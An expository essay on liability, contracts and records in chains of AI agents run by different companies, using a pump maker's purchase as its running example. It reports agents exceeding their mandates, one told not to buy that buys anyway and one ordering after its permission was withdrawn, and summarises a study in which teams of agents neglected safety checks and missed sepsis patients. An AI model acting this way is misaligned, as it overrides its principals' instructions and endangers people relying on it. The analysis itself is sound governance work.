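Older research on responsibility for software examined the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a program that it may be impossible to single out one as responsible. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued that these contributors now often belong to different organizations. Where a company used to build a purchased component into its own product, it now often sends data to a service that the supplier runs, controls and can change at any time.

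Such a chain can differ each time it runs, because the output of one service may determine which service comes next. The full list of participants may not be clear until the chain has produced its result. Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but often nobody further along. The horizon also limits what suppliers know about how their output is used. The document firm does not know whether its figures are for garden taps or drinking-water pumps, so it cannot judge how much a misplaced decimal point would matter.

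Cobbe and colleagues mostly described services that human developers had connected. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies the analysis to agents that recruit other agents. It gives three reasons why a company may not know about a risk in its chain: a supplier keeps the information confidential, the supplier has not noticed the risk itself, or the risk appears only when the components interact. A duty to disclose helps only with confidentiality. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would give developers and integrators a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would hardly reduce Microsoft's responsibilities.

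*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organizations. It starts from 36 model developers and uses software to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. A company can use the map to see which developers its vendors depend on. But the map leaves out private deals, such as a sourcing agent hiring a document firm for a $40 job.

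### The legal links between the companies

The pump maker's obvious claim is against the sourcing firm. A company that subcontracts part of a job generally still owes its customer the whole job, so the document firm's mistake can put the sourcing firm in breach, depending on what the sourcing firm promised. In *Wong Mee Wan v Kwan Kin Travel Services* (1995), a tourist on a package tour drowned after another company's employee crashed the speedboat she was in. The Privy Council held the tour company liable because it had undertaken to provide the trip, not merely to arrange for others to provide it. A sourcing firm that promises "suppliers that meet the specification" is in a similar position, but one that promises only to "connect customers with verification services" is probably liable only if it chose those services carelessly.

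Agency law may also apply, because the sourcing firm can be a legal agent if it acts on the pump maker's behalf. Its software cannot. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to its principal for what the subagent does. The agent needs authority to appoint one, though courts may find that authority implied for routine work such as reading certificates.

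The result is different if the sourcing firm hired the document firm in the pump maker's name and had authority to do so. The document firm works directly for the pump maker, on the terms the sourcing firm's agent accepted, and the sourcing firm is responsible only if it chose the document firm carelessly. If those terms cap the document firm's liability at $20,000 and the choice was reasonable, the pump maker bears the remaining $380,000. Whether the document firm was hired in the pump maker's name could depend on which company the software entered in the "customer" field of an order form.

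A sourcing firm can also be at fault for letting its agent choose freely. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses this under American law. A company that picks an AI agent without reasonable care may be liable for negligent selection if someone else suffers harm. Once that agent starts picking other agents, Gabison and Xian think a failure is more likely to count as negligent supervision. On that view, the sourcing firm would have to show that it restricted or monitored its agent's choices, not just that it bought a reputable agent.

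Companies often use flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to put its customer's terms into its own subcontracts. The pump maker could use one to require everyone in the chain to use its definitions of data fields and keep records for two years. But the clause binds only the sourcing firm. If the sourcing firm's agent accepts the document firm's standard terms, under which the document firm deletes everything after 30 days, the sourcing firm is in breach, but the records are still deleted.

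EU data protection law requires flow-down for personal data. A company that processes data for a customer needs the customer's authorization before engaging another processor. It must impose the same data protection duties on that processor, and it remains fully liable to the customer if the processor fails to meet them. Certificates for brass contain little personal data, so the pump maker would have to negotiate similar protection.

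The pump maker could also sue the document firm directly. English law lets an outsider enforce a term of someone else's contract if the contract says so or the term is meant to benefit the outsider, but the parties can exclude this right and often do. A negligence claim is difficult because the pump maker's loss is purely financial. American courts commonly allow claims over careless business information only if the supplier knew which person or limited group would rely on it, and the document firm knew only that a sourcing firm wanted a table.

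*Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994) shows when such a claim can succeed. Investors in the Lloyd's insurance market had hired agents, who delegated the underwriting to managing agents with whom the investors had no contract. The House of Lords let the investors sue the managing agents for negligence. But Lord Goff called the situation unusual and contrasted it with construction, where an owner ordinarily cannot sue a subcontractor for poor work because the parties chose to deal through a chain of contracts. The document firm's position looks more like that of the building subcontractor.

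### How liability caps divide a $400,000 loss

Suppose the sourcing firm is liable to the pump maker for the document firm's mistake, but its contract with the pump maker caps that liability at $100,000. The document firm's liability to the sourcing firm is capped at $20,000. Assume that no other exclusion applies and that everyone can pay.

The pump maker recovers $100,000 from the sourcing firm and bears the other $300,000. The sourcing firm recovers $20,000 from the document firm and bears $80,000. The document firm, which made the error, bears $20,000, or 5% of the loss.

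The sourcing firm could set the same $100,000 liability cap in its contract with the document firm as it has in its own contract with the pump maker. This would help the sourcing firm but not the pump maker, whose recovery depends only on the cap in its own contract. The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives. In the versions with insurance, the insured company pays the first $25,000 of its loss, and the sourcing firm's insurer keeps what the document firm pays.

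| Arrangement | Pump maker bears | Sourcing firm bears | Document firm bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of $100,000 and $20,000 | $300,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Both caps $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $100,000 | – |
| Both caps $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | – |
| Caps of $400,000 and $20,000 | $0 | $380,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Original caps, pump maker insures its own losses | $25,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $275,000 |
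| Caps of $400,000 and $20,000, sourcing firm has liability insurance | $0 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $355,000 |

The advantage of two $400,000 caps is that the company that made the error pays for it, but a firm that charges $40 for a job is unlikely to accept a $400,000 risk and may not have the money. If the document firm can pay only $60,000 before it goes bankrupt, the sourcing firm bears the remaining $340,000.

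Insurance covers damages that a company can't afford to pay, but it weakens the company's incentive to be careful unless the insurer asks how the company supervises its agents. Older policies may not address mistakes by another company's software, so the insured company also needs to check that its policy covers them.

The pump maker never signed the contract containing the $20,000 cap, so a successful direct claim against the document firm could exceed that amount. If the pump maker recovered its remaining $300,000 this way, the document firm would bear $320,000 and the sourcing firm $80,000. The document firm could avoid this by having the sourcing firm agree to reimburse it for such claims.

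### What model and agent providers accept

The document firm probably uses another company's model, so it may try to recover its $20,000 from the provider. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that providers used their service agreements to keep control of their technology while disclaiming responsibility for what happened when customers used it. The published terms of two major providers still largely fit that description.

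Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* supply the service and its outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement offers slightly more, warranting that the service will conform to its documentation in all material respects.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the provider's liability for errors | Fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
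| Indirect losses, including lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with a few exceptions |
| Claims for which the provider covers the customer | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims for which the customer covers the provider | Those related to the customer's inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to the customer's own applications, its content or prohibited uses |
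| Third parties' services | Not responsible | Not responsible |

If the document firm paid its provider $6,000 last year, it can recover at most $6,000 under the normal cap. It would probably get nothing from Anthropic, which never promised that the model would read a certificate correctly. The firm would have a stronger argument under OpenAI's warranty, but the documentation is unlikely to guarantee that the model will read every decimal point correctly. Under the same terms, the pump maker would bear at least most of the $13,500 loss from the surplus fittings if a faulty model update had caused it.

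The indemnities would not help either, since nobody claims that the table of lead contents infringes a copyright. Both companies also exclude copyright claims that arise from combining their services with technology from elsewhere, as a chain of agents does. If the pump maker sued OpenAI directly over the document firm's application, OpenAI's agreement would require the document firm to cover OpenAI's costs, without a cap.

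OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, are more explicit about agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The customer must also supervise its agents appropriately and is responsible for the transactions they make. Use of third-party apps is "at your own risk". Some trial products come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower.

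Providers have real reasons for such terms. A model developer does not know whether a customer is summarizing emails or checking drinking-water parts, and one bad update could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. But only the developer can fix the model, and a customer without access to it can do little to prevent the next error. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not in itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

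Courts may refuse to enforce some disclaimers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that terms placing all responsibility on users could be unconscionable, but it mainly discusses consumers, and courts would be less sympathetic to a pump maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components, but it compensates people, not companies, so it would not cover the cost of reworking the pumps. A large customer can try to negotiate better terms, while a smaller one might do better to buy from a specialist vendor that warrants its performance on a particular task, such as reading certificates with fewer than one error in 10,000 fields.

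### When responsibility can move with a task

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, May 2026) offers a theory of which tasks companies can safely hand to outside agents. Agents make it cheap to send work to another company, but responsibility for the result does not necessarily go with it. The theory depends on two properties of a task.

Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether a result is correct, complete and defensible enough to act on. Responsibility transferability is how far the duty to stand behind the result can move to another company, for example through a warranty, certification or insurance. A company may be able to check a result at low cost and still be unable to transfer responsibility for it. For example, a lawyer who has verified every citation in a brief remains responsible for filing it.

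Hydari and Muzaffar expect a component strategy when a task is easy to check and responsibility for it can be transferred. An outside agent then does the task as an interchangeable service. Otherwise, they expect an integrated strategy, in which the responsible organization may use outside software for bounded steps but keeps control of the evidence, the review and the final approval. A dual-track strategy suits work that includes both kinds of task. The company buys the first kind as services and keeps control of the rest.

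Document extraction is their clearest component. Someone can compare the table with the certificates or check a sample, and the vendor can promise a level of accuracy or redo faulty work. Audit sign-off is harder to check. An agent can retrieve invoices, compare contracts and flag odd payments, but the auditor's conclusion depends on the quality of the evidence and a judgment about which errors are large enough to matter. Checking that conclusion means repeating much of the audit, and professional rules keep the responsibility with the auditor. An auditing firm could therefore let its agent hire a service to flag odd payments, but not one to sign the audit opinion.

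The lead error suggests two limits to the theory. First, an extracted figure is easy to check only for a company that has the original. The sourcing firm had the certificates, but the pump maker saw only a recommendation, which made the figure harder for it to check. Second, companies may transfer little responsibility even when they could transfer more. The document firm could have warranted its work up to $400,000, but it accepted responsibility for only $20,000.

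Hydari and Muzaffar's approach is still useful to the pump maker. They treat scoring suppliers as a component and approving them as a decision the buyer should keep. Before approving the winning supplier, an employee could have checked that supplier's certificate alone, rather than dozens, and would have seen the 2.5% in a few minutes.

The theory also covers what happens when a company outsources a task it should have kept. Hydari and Muzaffar call one result "rule debt", by analogy with technical debt, the later cost of shortcuts in software. It builds up when a company's decision rules move out of its managed systems and into agents' instructions, where they often have no owner, version history or tests. Suppose an employee copies a lead limit of 0.25% from the pump maker's quality manual into the prompt of its purchasing agent, which passes the figure to the sourcing firm's agent. If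 the quality department later lowers the limit to 0.2%, both copies still contain the old figure, and the pump maker cannot search the sourcing firm's systems for the second copy.

The company that remains responsible for the decision bears the debt, even though other companies' agents apply the rule. The pump maker eventually has to find the copies, assign an owner to each, test them and reconcile them with the manual. It can avoid much of this work if its agent reads the limit from the manual at the start of each job and sends it with a version number.

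All of this is theory. Hydari and Muzaffar chose their examples to bring out the contrasts, and they state that these illustrations "are not empirical tests". An empirical test could compare companies that outsourced similar tasks and check whether those with high verification costs later brought the work back in-house or spent more on managing their agents' rules.

### What a company can require of its chain

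The pump maker can prohibit the sourcing firm's agent from engaging other companies' agents without approval. Because an agent can break a contract clause in a second, the sourcing firm's system should also block any agent that is not on an approved list. The clause should not ban all "third-party AI services", because a sourcing firm with an AI agent probably depends on an outside model provider and could be in breach on the first day.

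A strict ban also has drawbacks. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that AI supply chains let firms obtain technology, data and expertise that would otherwise be too expensive. Without the document firm, the sourcing firm might read the certificates with a worse tool and make more errors. It makes more sense to prohibit delegation only for tasks where errors are serious and hard to detect, such as the final judgment that a part is safe for drinking water.

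A second option is to require the sourcing firm to disclose every subcontracted agent. The chain may change between jobs, so a list attached to the contract soon goes out of date. The firm could instead give notice before adding a company to its approved list, and name the companies it used in each delivery. The notice should include the cap each subcontractor has accepted. A pump maker that learned of the $20,000 cap beforehand might have asked for better terms or tested the brass.

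Disclosure in the other direction can help too. If the sourcing firm tells the document firm that a maker of drinking-water pumps will rely on the table, the document firm can take more care, and the pump maker has a better argument for a direct claim. The document firm may respond by raising its price or adding a disclaimer. Neither kind of disclosure compensates anyone for the loss, though, and a small company may not have time to read the lists of subcontractors it receives.

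The third option is to make the sourcing firm answer for the whole chain, as if its own staff had done all the work. This is usually the best choice for the company at the start. The sourcing firm can negotiate with the document firm, check its work against the certificates and replace it, while the pump maker can do none of these things. The pump maker also needs to bring only one claim and does not have to establish which company made the error. (The sourcing firm still has to establish this if it wants its money back.)

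The sourcing firm will charge more for this promise, and the promise is worth only what the firm can pay. The pump maker should therefore set the cap near the largest plausible loss and ask for proof of insurance. A $5,000 cap may be plenty for a routine search for packing tape. If the sourcing firm refuses to go above $100,000 for the brass, the pump maker knows it would bear the remaining $300,000 and can decide whether to insure against that loss or have a laboratory test the first delivery.

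## Gaps between the organizations' internal approvals and records

Contracts and insurance determine who bears a loss after it happens. Companies rely on internal controls such as approvals, spending limits and logs to prevent losses and to explain those that still occur. The pump maker and its supplier might each have excellent controls, with a named person responsible for every limit and a complete log of its own agent's actions. An order between them can still go wrong, because each company's controls cover only its own side of the transaction.

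### Where the controls fail to meet

Suppose the pump maker needs 800 fittings in a special shape. Its agent sends the supplier an order containing the field "authorized: yes". The pump maker uses this field to mean that the order is within the agent's budget, but the supplier takes it to mean that the pump maker's engineer has approved the drawing and the factory can start. By the time the engineer rejects the drawing the next morning, the supplier has made all 800 fittings, priced at $7,200 in total, and nobody else will buy them.

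Reid and colleagues give "authorised" and "deadline" as examples of fields that two companies can interpret differently even if they use the same message format. Software that enforces the format can check that the "authorised" field contains a yes or a no, but not what the yes refers to, so neither agent reports an error when the interpretations differ.

A company can also withdraw a permission without the other company finding out. Suppose the pump maker ends its contract with the sourcing firm on a Friday and deletes the firm's account. The supplier keeps its own list of who may order for the pump maker, and nobody tells it to remove the firm. On Saturday the sourcing firm's agent, still working on an old task, orders $9,000 of fittings in the pump maker's name, and the supplier ships them. An auditor would find that the pump maker removed the account on time and that the supplier shipped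 only to an approved buyer.

Many online services have the same weakness. Once a user approves an app, the app can obtain an access token, which is data that other services accept as proof of permission. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the AI lecturer Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer accepts a token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent provider's system.

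Both companies can review transactions thoroughly and still catch a problem too late. Suppose each has a person check any transaction above $5,000 before it takes effect and read a sample of the rest on Mondays. Over a weekend, a faulty production forecast causes the pump maker's purchasing agent to change a delivery date 60 times. Each time, the supplier's sales agent cancels a truck for a $150 fee and books another. The fees come to $9,000, although no single step came near $5,000. A $1,000 limit on total fees would have stopped this after six cancellations, but the pump maker's system had no record of the fees, and the supplier's system treated each change as an ordinary customer request.

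On Monday the purchasing manager asks why nobody at the supplier stopped this. The supplier's head of IT is responsible for the sales agent, its sales director for customers and its warehouse manager for trucks, so the purchasing manager has no counterpart there. The sales director knows nothing about the agent's settings, and the head of IT cannot waive a fee.

In the analysis that Cranefield and Oren draw on, accountability includes a phase in which the party receiving an explanation can ask questions about it. Each company can question and sanction its own staff, but the supplier's head of IT has no duty to answer the purchasing manager's questions. The manager's only sanction is to buy elsewhere, which is a drastic response to a badly chosen setting.

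Each company may also assume that the other checks whether a part is suitable. The purchasing agent orders 2,000 fittings and mentions in a comment that the pumps will carry water at 80°C, but the seals in these fittings last only up to 60°C. Under their procedures, the supplier leaves the choice of part to the customer, and the pump maker relies on suppliers to object if a part is unsuitable. Either policy would work if the other company did the check. Here both companies follow their procedures, so neither does it, and the seals fail within a month.

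### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" is people's tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents show the same tendency.

In the main task, a single agent or a team of agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to make the program catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

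Each team had a manager agent, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coding agents, which could not message each other. All nine used the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Another model checked the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average difference between single agents and teams, though this is a statistical association because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random.

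Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to make the teams safer. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a safety document that the manager wrote for the team.

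The researchers also had agents build a news recommender meant to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
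|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The evidence from the news task is weaker. A safety lead alone made almost no difference there, and the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap between single agents and teams, which was not statistically significant.

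The agents in these teams shared a goal and a workspace, and had no reason to hide anything from each other. The pump maker and the supplier want different prices and cannot read each other's files. Neither can test the combined ordering process without the other's help, so untested combinations may be even more common between companies than within a team. But a company can lose a customer or a lawsuit if it neglects a check, so it has a motive to be careful that the nine agents lacked. We therefore can't estimate from the experiment how often two companies will each leave a check to the other.

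It does give some support to naming one party for each check instead of making everyone responsible for every check. For example, the pump maker and the supplier could agree that the supplier always checks whether a part suits the stated temperature. They can't copy the whole arrangement, because the safety lead could edit every file, and no pump maker would let its supplier edit the purchasing agent's mandate. A realistic substitute is a right to put an order on hold at both companies until someone answers a question about it.

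### Reconstructing a failed deal

Suppose the pump maker refuses to pay $7,200 for the special fittings. Both companies have accurate logs, but the pump maker filed the order under a purchase request and the supplier filed it under a factory job. The agents also exchanged three drafts that afternoon, two with the same price. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, meaning that the records exist but nobody can join them across the boundary between the companies. They propose that each company keep its own part of the log in a form that can be joined to the others'.

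The proposal starts with shared identity, which requires every agent to be linked to a company that takes responsibility for it and any counterparty to be able to check that link. Otherwise, the reconstructed trail could lead to an agent that belongs to none of the companies.

The companies also need a way to match their records of the same deal. Luitel suggests attaching a random number, called a task reference, to every message about a job and including it in every company's records. The number grants no authority by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each entry about a call between agents include a shared workflow number, the identities of both agents, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. The companies' clocks also have to agree, because a difference of a few seconds can change which message appears to have come first.

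The next requirement is a tamper-evident log, in which others can detect later changes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, and the company signs each one. If someone at the supplier changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 41. The supplier could still rewrite every entry from 40 onwards and sign them all again. The companies can detect this by sending each other their latest fingerprint every evening, because a rewritten log would conflict with the fingerprint already sent.

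Finally, each company signs the segment of the record that covers its own agents' actions. For the special fittings, the joined segments might look like this:

| Time | Company | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Pump maker | Budget check passed for $7,200 |
| 14:02:11 | Pump maker | Sent order with "authorized: yes" |
| 14:02:12 | Supplier | Received order with "authorized: yes" |
| 14:02:13 | Supplier | Treated drawing as approved and released job to factory |
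| 09:30, next day | Pump maker | Engineer rejected drawing |

The order arrived unchanged, so the companies can rule out a transmission error. They can also see that nobody at the pump maker had approved the drawing and that one word had different meanings in the two systems. They still have to work out which meaning governs, based on their contract and usual trade practice.

A digital signature proves that someone with the company's key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. According to Reid and colleagues, a signed segment proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. The company could have signed a false entry, left one out or had its key stolen. A signature also doesn't show that the agent had authority for what it did.

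A company's own log is weak evidence in its favour. If the pump maker claims that its agent cancelled an order at 3:40 p.m. and the supplier denies receiving the cancellation, the pump maker's signed log adds little support to its claim. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for what it observed. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log that makes changes detectable. A receipt signed by the supplier would be strong evidence that the cancellation arrived.

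Figuera acknowledges that the method can't reveal an action that has no receipt, that it fails if every service colludes with the agent's operator, and that services have no reason to issue receipts today. Two companies that trade regularly can address this last problem more easily, because each can insist on receipts as a condition of doing business. If a receipt for the cancellation does not arrive within a minute, the purchasing agent can alert an employee, who phones the supplier.

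Someone also has to keep the records compatible as the companies change their systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. On a marketplace, that could be the platform operator. If two companies deal directly, there may be no such operator, so their agreement should make one of them responsible.

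### What Google's payment protocol can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a working example of records that several companies can link together. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication. In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed record of permission, which is narrower than a company's overall mandate for its agent.

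Suppose a maintenance manager at the pump maker wants a replacement motor for a test bench and lets an agent buy it while the manager is away. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as a motor for at most $400. The manager approves them on a screen that no language model controls, which produces a signed record that includes the agent's public key.
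2. The agent chooses a motor, and the shop signs an offer with the item and the price.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign an acceptance of that exact offer and an authorization to pay for it.
4. The shop checks the offer against the manager's conditions. The company that holds the card details separately checks the payment.
5. The shop returns a signed receipt for the order, and its payment processor returns one for the payment. Even a rejection produces a receipt.

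In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the fingerprint of the shop's offer and checks that the acceptance, the payment and the receipts match. If they do, the records can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The manager can't plausibly deny setting a $400 limit, and the shop can't claim it offered a different motor.

Now suppose the motor costs $380 but runs on the wrong voltage. The manager never mentioned voltage, and the shop described the motor correctly. Every signature is valid and every check passes, yet the pump maker has a motor it can't use. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) explains that signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain but do not show that the cart matched what the person had asked for. Even if the manager had mentioned the voltage to the agent in an earlier message, AP2's signed records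 would not include it unless it became one of the approved conditions.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two steps that can reduce such errors. Before the agent can act in the user's absence, it must state what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm this. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also require the user to return and confirm it. Neither step helps if the manager reads "replacement motor, up to $400" and does not notice that the voltage is missing.

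The records are more helpful when someone has skipped a check. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports a discussion of an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. Under AP2, the shop must reject the purchase if the limit is among the signed conditions. If the shop accepts, the records would show that it failed to apply a condition it could read, which would be a strong argument against it in a dispute.

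They still do not determine who pays. The specification's scope excludes dispute resolution, how long companies keep the records and how others can retrieve them. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) also notes that AP2's records do not define escrow or reimbursement. Who pays for the $380 motor depends on the shop's returns policy, the card network's rules and the pump maker's contract with its agent's provider. If the shop doesn't take returns and the provider disclaims liability for errors, the pump maker probably keeps the motor and bears the loss.

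AP2's stated aim is to give payment networks supporting evidence for their own rules on accountability and liability. Leaving existing rules in place is reasonable, because card networks and national laws already allocate losses in different ways, and few networks or governments would adopt a protocol that overrode their rules. The networks are preparing to use such evidence. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card-standards body EMVCo is developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, information they do not routinely exchange today.

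Most orders between companies also involve more than AP2 covers. The current version does not specify how one agent passes its permission to another, so it would not link the pump maker to a document firm that the sourcing firm's agent hired. It does not establish whether anyone recorded the rest of the terms. When a shopping agent reads terms on a web page, the only record of what the page displayed is often the agent's own. In a test of 330 online merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full price, including any taxes and fees, at only 18.

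### Why companies may not share their records

The purchasing agent's complete log includes its $3.50 price ceiling, the quotes from other suppliers and perhaps the reason for a rush order. If the pump maker hands over the whole log in a dispute about one delivery, the supplier can use this information in the next negotiation.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* partly avoids this problem by recording only a fingerprint of each action's details, so someone can check the record without seeing sensitive data. In a dispute, the pump maker would reveal the one message at issue, and the supplier could confirm that its fingerprint matches the log. But a fingerprint of a price alone offers little protection, because a computer can try all 350 possible prices from one cent to $3.50 almost instantly. The company should therefore add a long random number to the price before calculating the fingerprint.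 If a dispute depends on more than a few messages, a neutral expert can read both logs and report only the relevant findings.

Logs can also contain personal data, such as the names of drivers and the employees who approved orders. Data protection law may limit how long companies can keep this data and where they can send it. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable gave the example of a ban on personal data exports in India. Even a random task reference can reveal a pattern of activity if many companies see it, so Luitel recommends that it be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

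Incompatible standards may be the hardest obstacle for a small company, because it can do little about them. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google may be unable to share an identity system, and that no institution is clearly in charge of connecting these systems. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single payment protocol will win. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes one effort to make the competing protocols work together.

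Governments have not closed this gap. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed to start with agents that operate inside an organization, and its first effort excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records. But according to Luitel, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

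Without waiting for a standard, two companies that trade regularly can agree on a shared task reference and write a table that maps one company's log fields to the other's. The pump maker would need a separate table for each supplier.

### Who has to prove what when records are missing

Sometimes nobody can link the records because a company deleted its log, never kept one or left out the task reference. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

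Normally the party that makes a claim has to prove it. Anita Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between agents at each handoff, a claimant has almost no chance of showing which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. The usual rule therefore favours whoever holds the money or the goods when records are missing. It can also reward poor record-keeping, since the supplier benefits if its missing log would have proved the pump maker's case.

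Courts have limited power to correct this. In American federal courts, for example, a judge can tell a jury to presume that a party's lost electronic records were unfavourable to it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A supplier whose system automatically deletes logs after 30 days would usually avoid this presumption, unless someone left the deletion running to keep the logs from the other side.

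A contract can go further by shifting the burden of proof to the company whose record is missing. Suppose the pump maker orders 2,000 fittings at $3 each, then reduces the order to 1,200 before they ship. The supplier ships 2,000 and claims that it never received the change. The pump maker produces its signed log segment containing the change, but the supplier has no log for that hour. Under the contract, the change would be presumed to have arrived on time unless the supplier could rebut this with other evidence, such as a network provider's record of an outage. If it can't, it has to take back 800 fittings or give up the $2,400 it charged for them.

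The main objection is that a dishonest pump maker could learn of the missing hour and invent a message to fill it. The evening exchange of fingerprints would make this difficult, because the pump maker would have to alter a log it had already committed to. The presumption should apply only to facts that the missing record would have contained, such as whether a message arrived, and not to whether the fittings were faulty.

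Small companies may object that they would lose more disputes because they are more likely to lose records. The pump maker could offer to store encrypted copies for them, or both companies could use an independent storage service. For disputes under $1,000, splitting the loss equally without an investigation may be cheapest.

If both companies lost their records, the presumptions cancel out and the ordinary burden of proof applies. If both have complete records but no one can match the entries, the company that dropped the task reference should have to show which ones belong together.

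Srinivasan's proposals, which include mandatory logging at every handoff, are aimed at legislators and mostly concern the companies that develop agents. One option for allocating liability is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. This would help a claimant who can't see what happened within the chain of agents, but the developer may know as little about a misunderstood field as the claimant does. In a dispute between two trading companies, it seems fairer to place the burden on whichever could have kept the record.

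Better still, organizations can avoid acting on weak evidence in the first place. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues use a rule from an existing framework that requires evidence of at least a minimum grade for any financially significant settlement. The pump maker and the supplier could similarly ship and pay only when both have signed the same version of the order.

### A procedure for two companies

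The companies can begin by pairing their responsible officers. For each subject, they name one person on each side and decide which company makes the final check:

| Subject | Pump maker | Supplier | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability of a part | Design engineer | Product engineer | Supplier |
| Approval of a drawing | Design engineer | Factory planner | Pump maker |
| Unusual prices | Purchasing manager | Sales director | Supplier |
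| Repeated delivery changes | Production planner | Warehouse manager | Supplier |
| Withdrawn permissions | Head of IT | Head of IT | The company that withdraws them |

Each officer needs a deputy and a phone number that a person answers. Officers should be able to pause a disputed order at both companies and get a written answer from their counterpart within two working days. This gives the purchasing manager someone at the supplier who has to respond to questions, and a consequence short of ending the relationship.

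Before the agents commit to a deal, both send a structured acknowledgement of its terms, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Ordinary software, not the model, compares the two messages and checks that both agents still have permission. The acknowledgement should contain specific facts, such as the name of the engineer who approved drawing 17 and the date of approval, instead of a vague entry like "authorized: yes". If the pump maker's agent can't fill in those details, the factory doesn't start.

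A person at each company must approve large orders, as well as small ones once their combined value or fees pass a limit. If an error gets past these checks, the order can still be cancelled within the window set by the companies' framework agreement. For standard fittings, an automatic comparison is probably enough. If employees had to confirm every $300 order, they would soon approve them without reading them.

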